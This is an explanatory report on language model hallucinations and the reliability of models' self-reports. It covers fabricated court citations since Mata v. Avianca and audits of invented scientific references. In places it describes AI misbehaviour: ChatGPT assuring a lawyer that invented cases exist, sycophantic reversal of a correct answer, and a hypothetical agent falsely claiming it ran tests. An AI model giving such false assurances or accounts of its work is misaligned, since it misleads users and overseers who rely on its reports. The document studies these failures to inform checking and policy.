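# Known failure modes of language models and the reliability of their reports about their own errors

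## What language models get wrong and how they can report it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models. People use them to find facts, draft legal briefs, summarise research and write software. Much of their output is correct, but some is false, and the false parts tend to read as smoothly as the true ones. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements that language models generate.

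A user who doubts a language model's answer can ask the model whether it is sure, where a figure came from, or whether it really ran a calculation. The reply is a self-report, which means anything a model says about its own answer, confidence, reasoning, actions or limits. The same model produces both the answer and the self-report, so judging how reliable the self-report is requires evidence. This reliability matters in practice to teachers, judges, editors and officials who receive machine-written text.

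### How a model produces text

*Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that models work on tokens, which are often whole words but can also be parts of words or punctuation marks. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness that favours likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers.

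Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gave two examples. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will most likely produce "Neil Armstrong". Given "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it will most likely produce "the Shire". The model performs the same operation in both cases, even though the first completion states a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel.

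The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody labels the statements in that text as true or false. Models learn spelling well because it follows regular patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model has little to learn from if the training text mentions it once or never. The model still produces a date, because a date fits the sentence.

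A pretrained model can continue text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on feedback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods. Developers may train the model on selected examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can come from human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics and programming, from checking whether the answer is right. Feedback also shapes habits such as guessing, since most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know". All this training happens before the model goes into use, and no rater is present when a member of the public asks it a question.

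Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The steps help with long problems because later tokens can build on earlier ones. But the model generates these steps through the same token-by-token process as the answer.

Nothing in this process looks a claim up. The model does not consult a table of facts before it produces a name or a date, and no later stage compares the finished sentence with a source. A lookup needs a tool, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator, and tools belong to the system around the model. (GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts.)

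Claude Platform Docs' *Web search tool* describes how this works in one product. Once a developer has made search available, the model can request a search by including a correctly formatted request in its output. The surrounding software then runs the query and adds the results to the text from which the model continues. According to the documentation, Claude answers directly, without searching, when a request draws on "stable knowledge", which includes established facts. When Claude does search, the results make a correct continuation much more likely, but the model still generates the answer token by token and can misstate what it has just retrieved.

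A language model seems to hold some information about whether its own answer is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, cites earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about factual accuracy and uncertainty. Shanahan's argument that the internal mechanisms of a bare model cannot be sensitive to the truth of the words it predicts now looks too strong. The findings don't settle the harder question of whether such signals ever affect what a model says about itself.

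### The main failure modes

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work or court decision that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong titles. One answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", from Harvard in 2005. The title is believable for a researcher in that field, so a reader might never think to check it. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite court cases invented in the same way.

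Misattribution is harder to spot because the cited source is real but does not support the claim the model cites it for. If a chatbot cited Shanahan's paper for a measured error rate, a librarian could quickly confirm that the paper exists, but would have to open it to find that it is a philosophical essay with no such measurement. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) lists misattributed and fabricated citations among the failures particular to scholarly question answering.

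Many errors involve no citation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn, so the model confidently gave wrong dates despite the instruction.

A model can also contradict a document that the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. Researchers often call this a faithfulness error, and use "factuality error" for output that conflicts with real-world facts. Users can check for faithfulness errors against the document they supplied, without having to find outside evidence.

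Language models can make reasoning and counting errors even in very simple tasks. DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in DEEPSEEK as two or three in each of ten trials, but the correct number is one. This is probably partly because the model processes tokens, which may combine several letters, so it doesn't handle the word letter by letter unless it spells it out first.

Language models sometimes give a correct answer and then abandon it when the user objects. For example, a model correctly states that Burundi lies south of Rwanda, the user wrongly replies that the country to the south is Uganda, and the model apologises and agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy. The user's objection adds a firm correction to the text, which makes agreement a likely continuation, and perhaps one that human raters have tended to reward.

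The last failure is an agent's false account of its own work. Agents are models that use tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. Suppose an agent repairs a program and then reports that it ran all the tests and they passed, when it ran none. The repair may still be good. To discover that the report is false, someone has to check the log of what the agent did, because an encyclopedia or library catalogue has no record of it.

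Some researchers object to the word "hallucination" for these errors. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, but a language model answering a text question perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, used the term to show how a choice of metaphor can change how people understand the technology. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, prefers "confabulation", the clinical word for false memories produced without intent to deceive, because "hallucination" implies an error of perception. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects both words, arguing that "confabulation" also presumes an agent with some stance towards knowledge.

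*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines "confabulation" more narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, so it may change when only the random sampling differs. A misconception that a model learned from its training text and repeats every time would not count. "Hallucination" remains the common term, and using it does little harm as long as nobody takes it for an explanation of the error.

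### Four kinds of self-report

A model that multiplies 17 by 24 and correctly answers 408 can then make four kinds of statement about that answer. To be accurate, each kind has to match a different set of facts.

A model may add that it is 95% sure of its answer. This is stated confidence, the certainty a model expresses in words or as a number, and it can be tested by checking how often answers with that label are right. Stated confidence is generated text, and it can differ from the confidence that researchers compute from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. Steyvers and Peters (2025) draw this distinction in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*.

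The user may instead show the model its finished answer and ask whether it is right. This is a self-check, and the reply is a verdict. The model can now read the whole answer and rework the sum, which it could not do while producing the first digit. For its verdicts to be useful, the model must reject wrong answers and accept right ones. A model that always approves its answer, or always retracts it when asked, does only one of these.

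Asked how it multiplied 17 by 24 to get 408, a model may reply that it multiplied 17 by 20, then 17 by 4, and added the results. This method gives the right answer, but the model may not have used it. The explanation is common in textbooks, so a model could repeat it after computing the answer in a different way. Researchers can test the explanation by examining the computation inside the model, or by altering that computation to see whether the explanation changes. They call a report about an internal state introspective when it depends on that state and could not have been inferred from the visible text alone.

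Finally, the model may claim to have checked the result with a calculator, which can be verified in the log. In the sample exchange in the Claude documentation, the reply opens with a sentence telling the reader about a search, followed by a separate block of data that contains the query and triggers the search. Token-by-token generation doesn't guarantee that the two will appear together, so a model can announce or report a calculation that never took place.

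The model in this example could be right to be 95% sure and right in its verdict, but wrong about its method and about the calculator. An agent could accurately list every command it ran and still be far too confident that the result works. Each kind of self-report can be reliable or unreliable independently of the others, although the abilities might still tend to go together in practice. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) review confidence, awareness of the limits of knowledge, explanations of decisions and introspection as separate lines of research, and they know of no work on whether a single general mechanism underlies them. Until there is such work, a good record on one kind of self-report is weak evidence about another.

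### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the easiest self-report to score because it is a number or can be converted into one. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A single answer cannot show this, because an answer given at 80% confidence may be right or wrong even if the model is well calibrated. The tester has to collect many answers, group them by stated confidence and count how many in each group are right. The table does this for 200 imaginary answers.

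| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (confidence minus accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | +20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0 points |
| 50% | 40 | 24 | 60% | −10 points |

At 90% stated confidence, the model got 70 answers out of 100 right, so it was overconfident by 20 percentage points. At 50%, it was underconfident by 10 points. Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is (100 × 20 + 60 × 0 + 40 × 10) / 200 = 12 points.

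Calibration does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which matters to anyone deciding which answers to check. A model that gets 70 out of 100 answers right and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. Another model with the same 70 right answers might give 99% confidence to each of them and 95% to each of the 30 wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, because none of the answers at 95% is right, but someone who knew this pattern could discard every answer below 97% and keep only correct ones.

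The second model has discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. (Steyvers and Peters call it metacognitive sensitivity.) The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) specifies that ties count as half. The model that always states 70% therefore scores 0.5, and the one that alternates between 99% and 95% scores 1. The model in the table scores about 0.54, so its confidence is barely better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

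Whether calibration or discrimination matters depends on the use. A doctor who weighs a model's "90% sure" against the risk of a treatment needs calibration, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with that confidence are correct. A system that passes doubtful cases to a person or a slower model needs discrimination, as *System Switch* (2026) argues for a fast model that must detect when to stop and hand over. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC partly because models' stated confidence figures are often badly scaled, and AUROC depends only on their order.

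Bad scaling is also the easier fault to repair. A tester with enough answers of known correctness can work out that a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and relabel its "90%" as 70%, at least for similar questions. Relabelling doesn't help if the model gives every answer the same confidence.

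## Invented cases in court filings since Mata v. Avianca

Courts decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers cite those decisions in a form that lets anyone find them. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. When a language model invents a case, the citation still gives a particular page, and a reader who looks there finds something else. Fabricated references are therefore unusually easy to expose in court, and judges often write down what they find.

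### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and needed earlier cases to support this. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, dated 22 June 2023, describes what they did next.

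Schwartz, who did the research, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's legal database, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue the point, and it produced general statements without any cases. Then he told it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and it supplied names, citations and summaries. These requests were worded as if such cases existed, which made a list of cases a likely continuation whether they did or not.

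LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March, because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca had checked it for style and grammar but had not read any of the cited cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. The court's own search also failed, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared. Attached were eight supposed decisions, mostly as excerpts, including six that ChatGPT had generated.

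One of the six invented cases in *Mata* was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese and then becomes a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Its docket number and Federal Reporter citation belong to other cases. Several of the decisions it cites do not exist, and others are real but irrelevant. Judge Castel described its legal analysis as "gibberish". Another invented case, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent.

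In late May Schwartz gave the court screenshots of a conversation in which he had asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". ChatGPT replied that Varghese "does indeed exist" and that he could find the cases it had supplied on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of US law.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. His May affidavit suggested that ChatGPT had reassured him before he submitted the cases. In June he said that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions on 4 May. By then he already suspected the cases were invented, he said, and the answer confirmed his suspicion. If the second account is right, ChatGPT's assurance did not mislead him. Castel counted the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

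On either account, ChatGPT's assurance did not verify the citation, because both came from the same process. Verification requires comparing a claim with a source outside the model that made it. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that ChatGPT looked anything up in Westlaw or LexisNexis before naming them. Schwartz's firm subscribed to neither. One conversation isn't enough to measure how often models endorse their own mistakes, which requires controlled experiments on self-checks.

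Schwartz had also searched for the full "Varghese" decision and could not find it. The failed search correctly indicated that the case did not exist, but he trusted the chatbot and assumed the decision was unpublished or hard to access.

Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented decision. He did not object to lawyers using AI. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the two lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

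Judge Castel attached a copy of the invented case, "Varghese", to his decision as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), both Westlaw and Lexis initially loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days. By June 2026, only one other court had cited "Varghese", in a decision disciplining a lawyer over hallucinated cases.

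### How many cases there are, and who files them

The main record of cases since *Mata* is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris and began collecting decisions in April 2025. It held about 712 decisions from around the world at the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

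The quarterly numbers have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, but the recent figures will probably rise because he finds many decisions late. These figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, and the database held only about 712 when that year began. So roughly a quarter of the older cases were added later, and the drop between the second and third quarters may turn out smaller than it looks.

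Each database entry is a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content. Charlotin also includes some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI, which he describes as a judgement call. Many entries record only a warning. The database leaves out fakes that a colleague caught before filing, that a judge ignored without comment, or that nobody noticed. The UNC Law Library article calls it "somewhat chilling" that the record shows only people who got caught.

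*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, counted about 955 documented cases among roughly 40 million US court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. An error rate can't be calculated from these figures because the count is a minimum and the 40 million cases include many in which nobody used AI or filed a brief citing earlier decisions.

Most of the filings come from people without lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database on 12 October 2026, when it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States. Self-represented people accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 dated 2023 and 14 dated 2024 to 207 dated 2025 and 361 dated 2026 up to that date. The tool that produced the error is usually unknown. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in lawyers'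 entries, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

The pattern in the United Kingdom is similar. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee classed 64% of his first 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. His list is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed incidents. Lee knew of two or three UK cases in February 2025, and wrote that he had been wrong to expect better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

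In a recent English case, a senior prosecutor from the Crown Prosecution Service cited an invented precedent in the High Court. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. A ban on chatbots might not have prevented this, because search engines now show AI-written answers to people who didn't ask for them.

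### Research tools built for lawyers

Companies that sell legal research software have tried to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes its answer from the results of a legal database search. Magesh, Surani and colleagues quote vendors' claims for this method, including LexisNexis's guarantee of "hallucination-free" legal citations and Casetext's description of hallucinations as eliminated.

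Magesh and colleagues tested leading products of this kind and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Their study appeared in a journal in 2025, but they had tested the products earlier, and the companies have since changed them. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises reading the results with caution. The results show that retrieval did not remove the problem in the first generation of tools, but they don't measure how often the current versions fail.

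Errors can come from the search as well as the model, and *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) adds that the two can interact. Such errors still appear in court filings. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel for *United States v. Farris*. According to Vaquill, the judges said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology ...".

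Newer tests of general chatbots show mixed results. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. Early GPT-4o models did much better than the GPT-3.5 models, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations. At that rate, a brief with 30 citations would contain about two hallucinated ones on average. GPT-5.1 is no longer a current model, and paid products may do better. But people who can't afford a lawyer are likely to use a free product.

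The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often shows up as false quotations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a recent test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that courts had since set aside. The models also sometimes dropped a client's strong arguments or made needless concessions, which no citation database would flag.

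### What a lookup can catch

Checking whether a case exists is now free and quick for most US decisions. CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, where Hicks works, lets anyone paste in a citation and see the case it leads to. Developers can check a whole brief at once against more than 18 million citations. The service does not check for misattribution, so finding it still takes a careful reading of the decision.

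Liu, Stammbach and Henderson tested how well GPT-5 could find bad citations, both alone and with the ability to search legal databases and the web. They planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had today's chatbots, and also used 300 entries from an older set of machine-written case summaries. With search, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the bad citations, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. The table gives its results with search for each kind of error.

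| Error | What a checker needs | Share caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A citation database | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case from the one named | A citation database | 97.1% |
| The case is right but the page is wrong | The decision with its official page numbers | 18.2% |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim (misattribution) | The text of the decision and a careful reading | 84.0% |

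GPT-5 did badly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official pagination needed to verify them. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson contrast this with Canada, where the free service CanLII covers every jurisdiction, so a court can reasonably expect even a person without a lawyer to check that a case exists.

These figures show how many planted errors the model found, but not how often it flagged a correct citation as bad. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), the paper describing the test, reports 1,107 bad citations among 4,499, about one in four, and explains that this proportion does not reflect the real rate in machine-written documents. False alarms matter because a clerk has to look at each one, and they make up a larger share of what a checker flags when bad citations are rarer.

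### Penalties

Most courts that find an invented case do not impose a large fine. Among the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a monetary amount above one dollar. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The filing in that case no longer cited the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supposedly supported, which the court called a coverup.

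Penalties from autumn 2026 vary just as much:

- In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A citation lookup would have been useless here, because the fabrication concerned the evidence in the case.
- In October, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case.
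- In November, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

The Delaware result is consistent with Feldman's (2026) review of 100 recent cases, *After the Hallucination*, which found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline penalty, while candour, delay, concealment and blaming others often affect the final one. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

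Judges on the same case can disagree about how to respond to false citations. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority responded to a lawyer's false citations with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", while the dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases.

### What courts require

Castel punished Schwartz and LoDuca under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, anyone who signs a court paper, including a person without a lawyer, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not existing law. He added that the duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is false can't keep relying on it.

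Under American Bar Association guidance, the people who run law firms must also set clear policies on AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Some judges now expect lawyers to check the other side's filings too. An ABA Journal article from June 2026, reposted by Currier (2026), reports that courts had admonished lawyers for failing to notice and report an opponent's fake citations.

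Some courts have considered going further by requiring filers to certify that someone has checked a filing's contents or to disclose whether they used AI. Two federal appeals courts have taken different approaches to certification. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases and declined to adopt one. The Ninth Circuit, in *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, imposed a certification requirement only on the firm involved, for two years. It also fined the firm's lawyers in the case $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It instructed lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the error's source.

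In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (quoted by UNC Law Library). This seems better than requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, because it applies whatever tool the filer used. Disclosure doesn't help a judge decide whether a case such as "Varghese" exists, and a lawyer may not realise that a search result was machine-written. The Florida rule plainly covers invented cases, but "accurately cited" may not cover a real case that doesn't support the argument.

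A careless correction can turn one error into another. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed invented quotation marks from a brief but left the false statements of law in place. After that edit, checking the brief's quotations would not reveal those false statements.

### Whether new rules would help

One argument for leaving the rules alone is that another certificate would hardly have stopped LoDuca in Mata. He signed the brief under penalty of perjury, then swore to an affidavit whose contents he had not checked. Lawyers already have to read what they cite, and courts can already fine, suspend or remove those who don't. The documented cases are also few compared with the number of lawsuits. Charlotin himself told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered".

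Those who want new measures point out that the existing system makes extra work for other people, as when Avianca's lawyers and the court had to search for decisions that did not exist. In 2025 a federal judge in Indiana, quoted by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, wrote that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Most invented cases come from people who have no lawyer and may never have heard of Rule 11. Liu and her co-authors found no mention of AI in courts' instructions to these people, giving a New Jersey guide from December 2024 as an example. They want courts to explain the risk and the possible penalties, and to provide easy tools for checking. They also suggest that courts automatically screen citations when someone files a document.

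*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) includes two other proposals. Shay Elbaum would make filers attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. The copies could be fake, as in Mata, where Schwartz answered an order for copies with text from ChatGPT. But anyone who read that text could see that something was wrong, so the requirement would still help if someone read the copies. Oliver Roberts would make courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office, which would give better data on how common the problem is.

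There is little evidence that rules or penalties have reduced the number of invented cases. The Mata decision made news around the world, and entries involving US lawyers rose every year afterward. Lawyers' use of AI also grew, so the rise doesn't prove the penalty failed. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The error rate per brief could therefore have fallen while the total rose. The decline during 2026 is also weak evidence that enforcement works, because Charlotin attributes it mainly to technology.

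The database also can't show whether Florida's rule works. A court that takes fake citations more seriously may write more decisions about them, which would make a successful rule look like a failure. A better test would be to check every citation in random samples of filings from before and after the rule, both in Florida and in a state without such a rule.

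## References to papers that do not exist

Researchers can count fabricated references in scientific papers more directly than invented court cases, because millions of papers are free to download and public indexes cover most of what scholars publish. In 2026, two teams each checked about 100 million references. One estimated that 146,932 fabricated references appeared in 2025, while the other found 4,046 in just over three years.

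### Two audits with very different totals

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

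Zhao and colleagues searched for each title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. Many of the others were websites or titles the software had misread. After they removed or repaired these, 1.54% of the references were still missing, and they searched for those in Google Scholar. Some references were already impossible to find before chatbots existed, so they used the share from before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to December.

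This method estimates the number of fabricated references without identifying them. It also assumes that ordinary failures stayed as common as before. If indexes had become slower to add new papers, for example, the estimate would be too high, although the team's sensitivity tests gave similar results.

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual fake references instead. In 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, they checked the references that had a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to one record in the main index of biomedical research. If the record didn't match the reference, software filters and a language model (Claude 3.5 Haiku) screened out mismatches that were only differences in formatting. The system then searched four databases for each remaining reference and counted it as fabricated only if none of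 them contained it.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprints from three servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central | Open-access papers in PubMed Central |
| Period | 2020 to 2025 | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
| References left out | Those that seemed non-academic | 28.5 million without a PubMed identifier |
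| Allowance for ordinary errors | Subtracted the rate from before 2023 | Screened each flagged reference |
| Result | About 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period, in 2,810 papers |

Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

Differences in the archives searched explain only part of the gap between the totals. For August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central, apparently scaled up from their sample, against 3,353 on arXiv, 767 on SSRN and 478 on bioRxiv. PubMed Central, which Topaz and colleagues also searched, made up nearly two-thirds of that monthly total, and its estimate for the month was twice what Topaz and colleagues found in three years. The rates also differ. In late 2025 Topaz and colleagues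 found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references they checked, while Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is some 20 times higher.

Most of the difference probably arises because Topaz and colleagues left out references without identifiers. An invented article has no PubMed record, so a reference to it will usually have no identifier, unless the model made one up or a publisher's software attached the nearest match. Topaz and colleagues describe the references they left out as mostly websites, books and reports, but these would also include invented articles without an identifier. Topaz and colleagues also used a narrower definition. A real paper with a badly garbled title could add to Zhao and colleagues' excess, whereas Topaz and colleagues tried to screen out such errors. Their count of 4,046 is therefore close to a minimum, and Zhao and colleagues'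 larger estimate is the better guide to the scale of the problem if its baseline holds.

### How an automated check works

A paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, cited "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the Journal of Software Engineering in 2023. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (*GhostCite*, 2026) found this reference by running their program, CiteVerifier, on 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences.

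The program splits a reference into authors, title, journal and year. It looks for the title in DBLP, an index of computer science, then in Google Scholar, then on the open web. If all of these fail, a language model splits the text again in case the first attempt went wrong, and the search restarts. The program then compares the title letter by letter with the closest one it found, and flags the reference if the two are less than about 90% alike. Finally, a person looks for the flagged work by hand, but this search did not find the watermarking paper.

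Suppose the citation for the same claim about source code had instead been "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". That paper exists, so the title, authors and year would match and the check would pass. But AugMix is a method for image classifiers, so the citation would be a misattribution.

Many checkers also compare authors and identifiers, which catches references that are partly real. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation whose title resembled that of one of his own preprints. The citation named Nature as the journal, though the work had never appeared there, and its DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign) did not lead to the preprint. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives an example with the correct title and venue but entirely wrong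 authors. Checks that compare only titles, like those of Zhao and Xu and their colleagues, would accept it.

Most flagged references turn out to be false alarms. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants spent about a month sorting. They found that 1,301 were valid and 490 were non-academic sources such as websites and code repositories. The other 739 were invalid; 603 could not be traced and 136 had seriously wrong details. The computing education audit started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30. According to *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), several commercial checkers return only a verdict of real or fake, without naming the wrong field, so a user can't easily tell an invented paper from a real one with a misspelt author's name.

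Topaz and colleagues report a precision of 91% for their system, meaning that 91% of the references it labelled as fabricated really were. They base this estimate on 500 entries that three people reviewed independently. At that rate, around 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms. Precision does not measure how many fabricated references the system missed, because estimating that requires checking references it accepted.

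Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that their program had accepted and found none invalid. But that result is compatible with up to about 0.7% of accepted references being invalid. Out of 2.2 million references, that would be more than 15,000, far more than the program caught.

Fabricated references become harder to detect as authors copy them. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. Their check accepted a title if several papers consistently cited it, so an invented paper could pass once enough authors had copied the reference.

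### Asking models for references

Xu and colleagues measured how often models invent references by asking 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 papers in 40 fields of computer science. They found that half of the 331,809 usable references they collected were invalid. With both search settings combined, the invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek to 95% for Hunyuan.

| Model | Invalid, search off | Invalid, search on |
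|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 42.3% | 41.5% |
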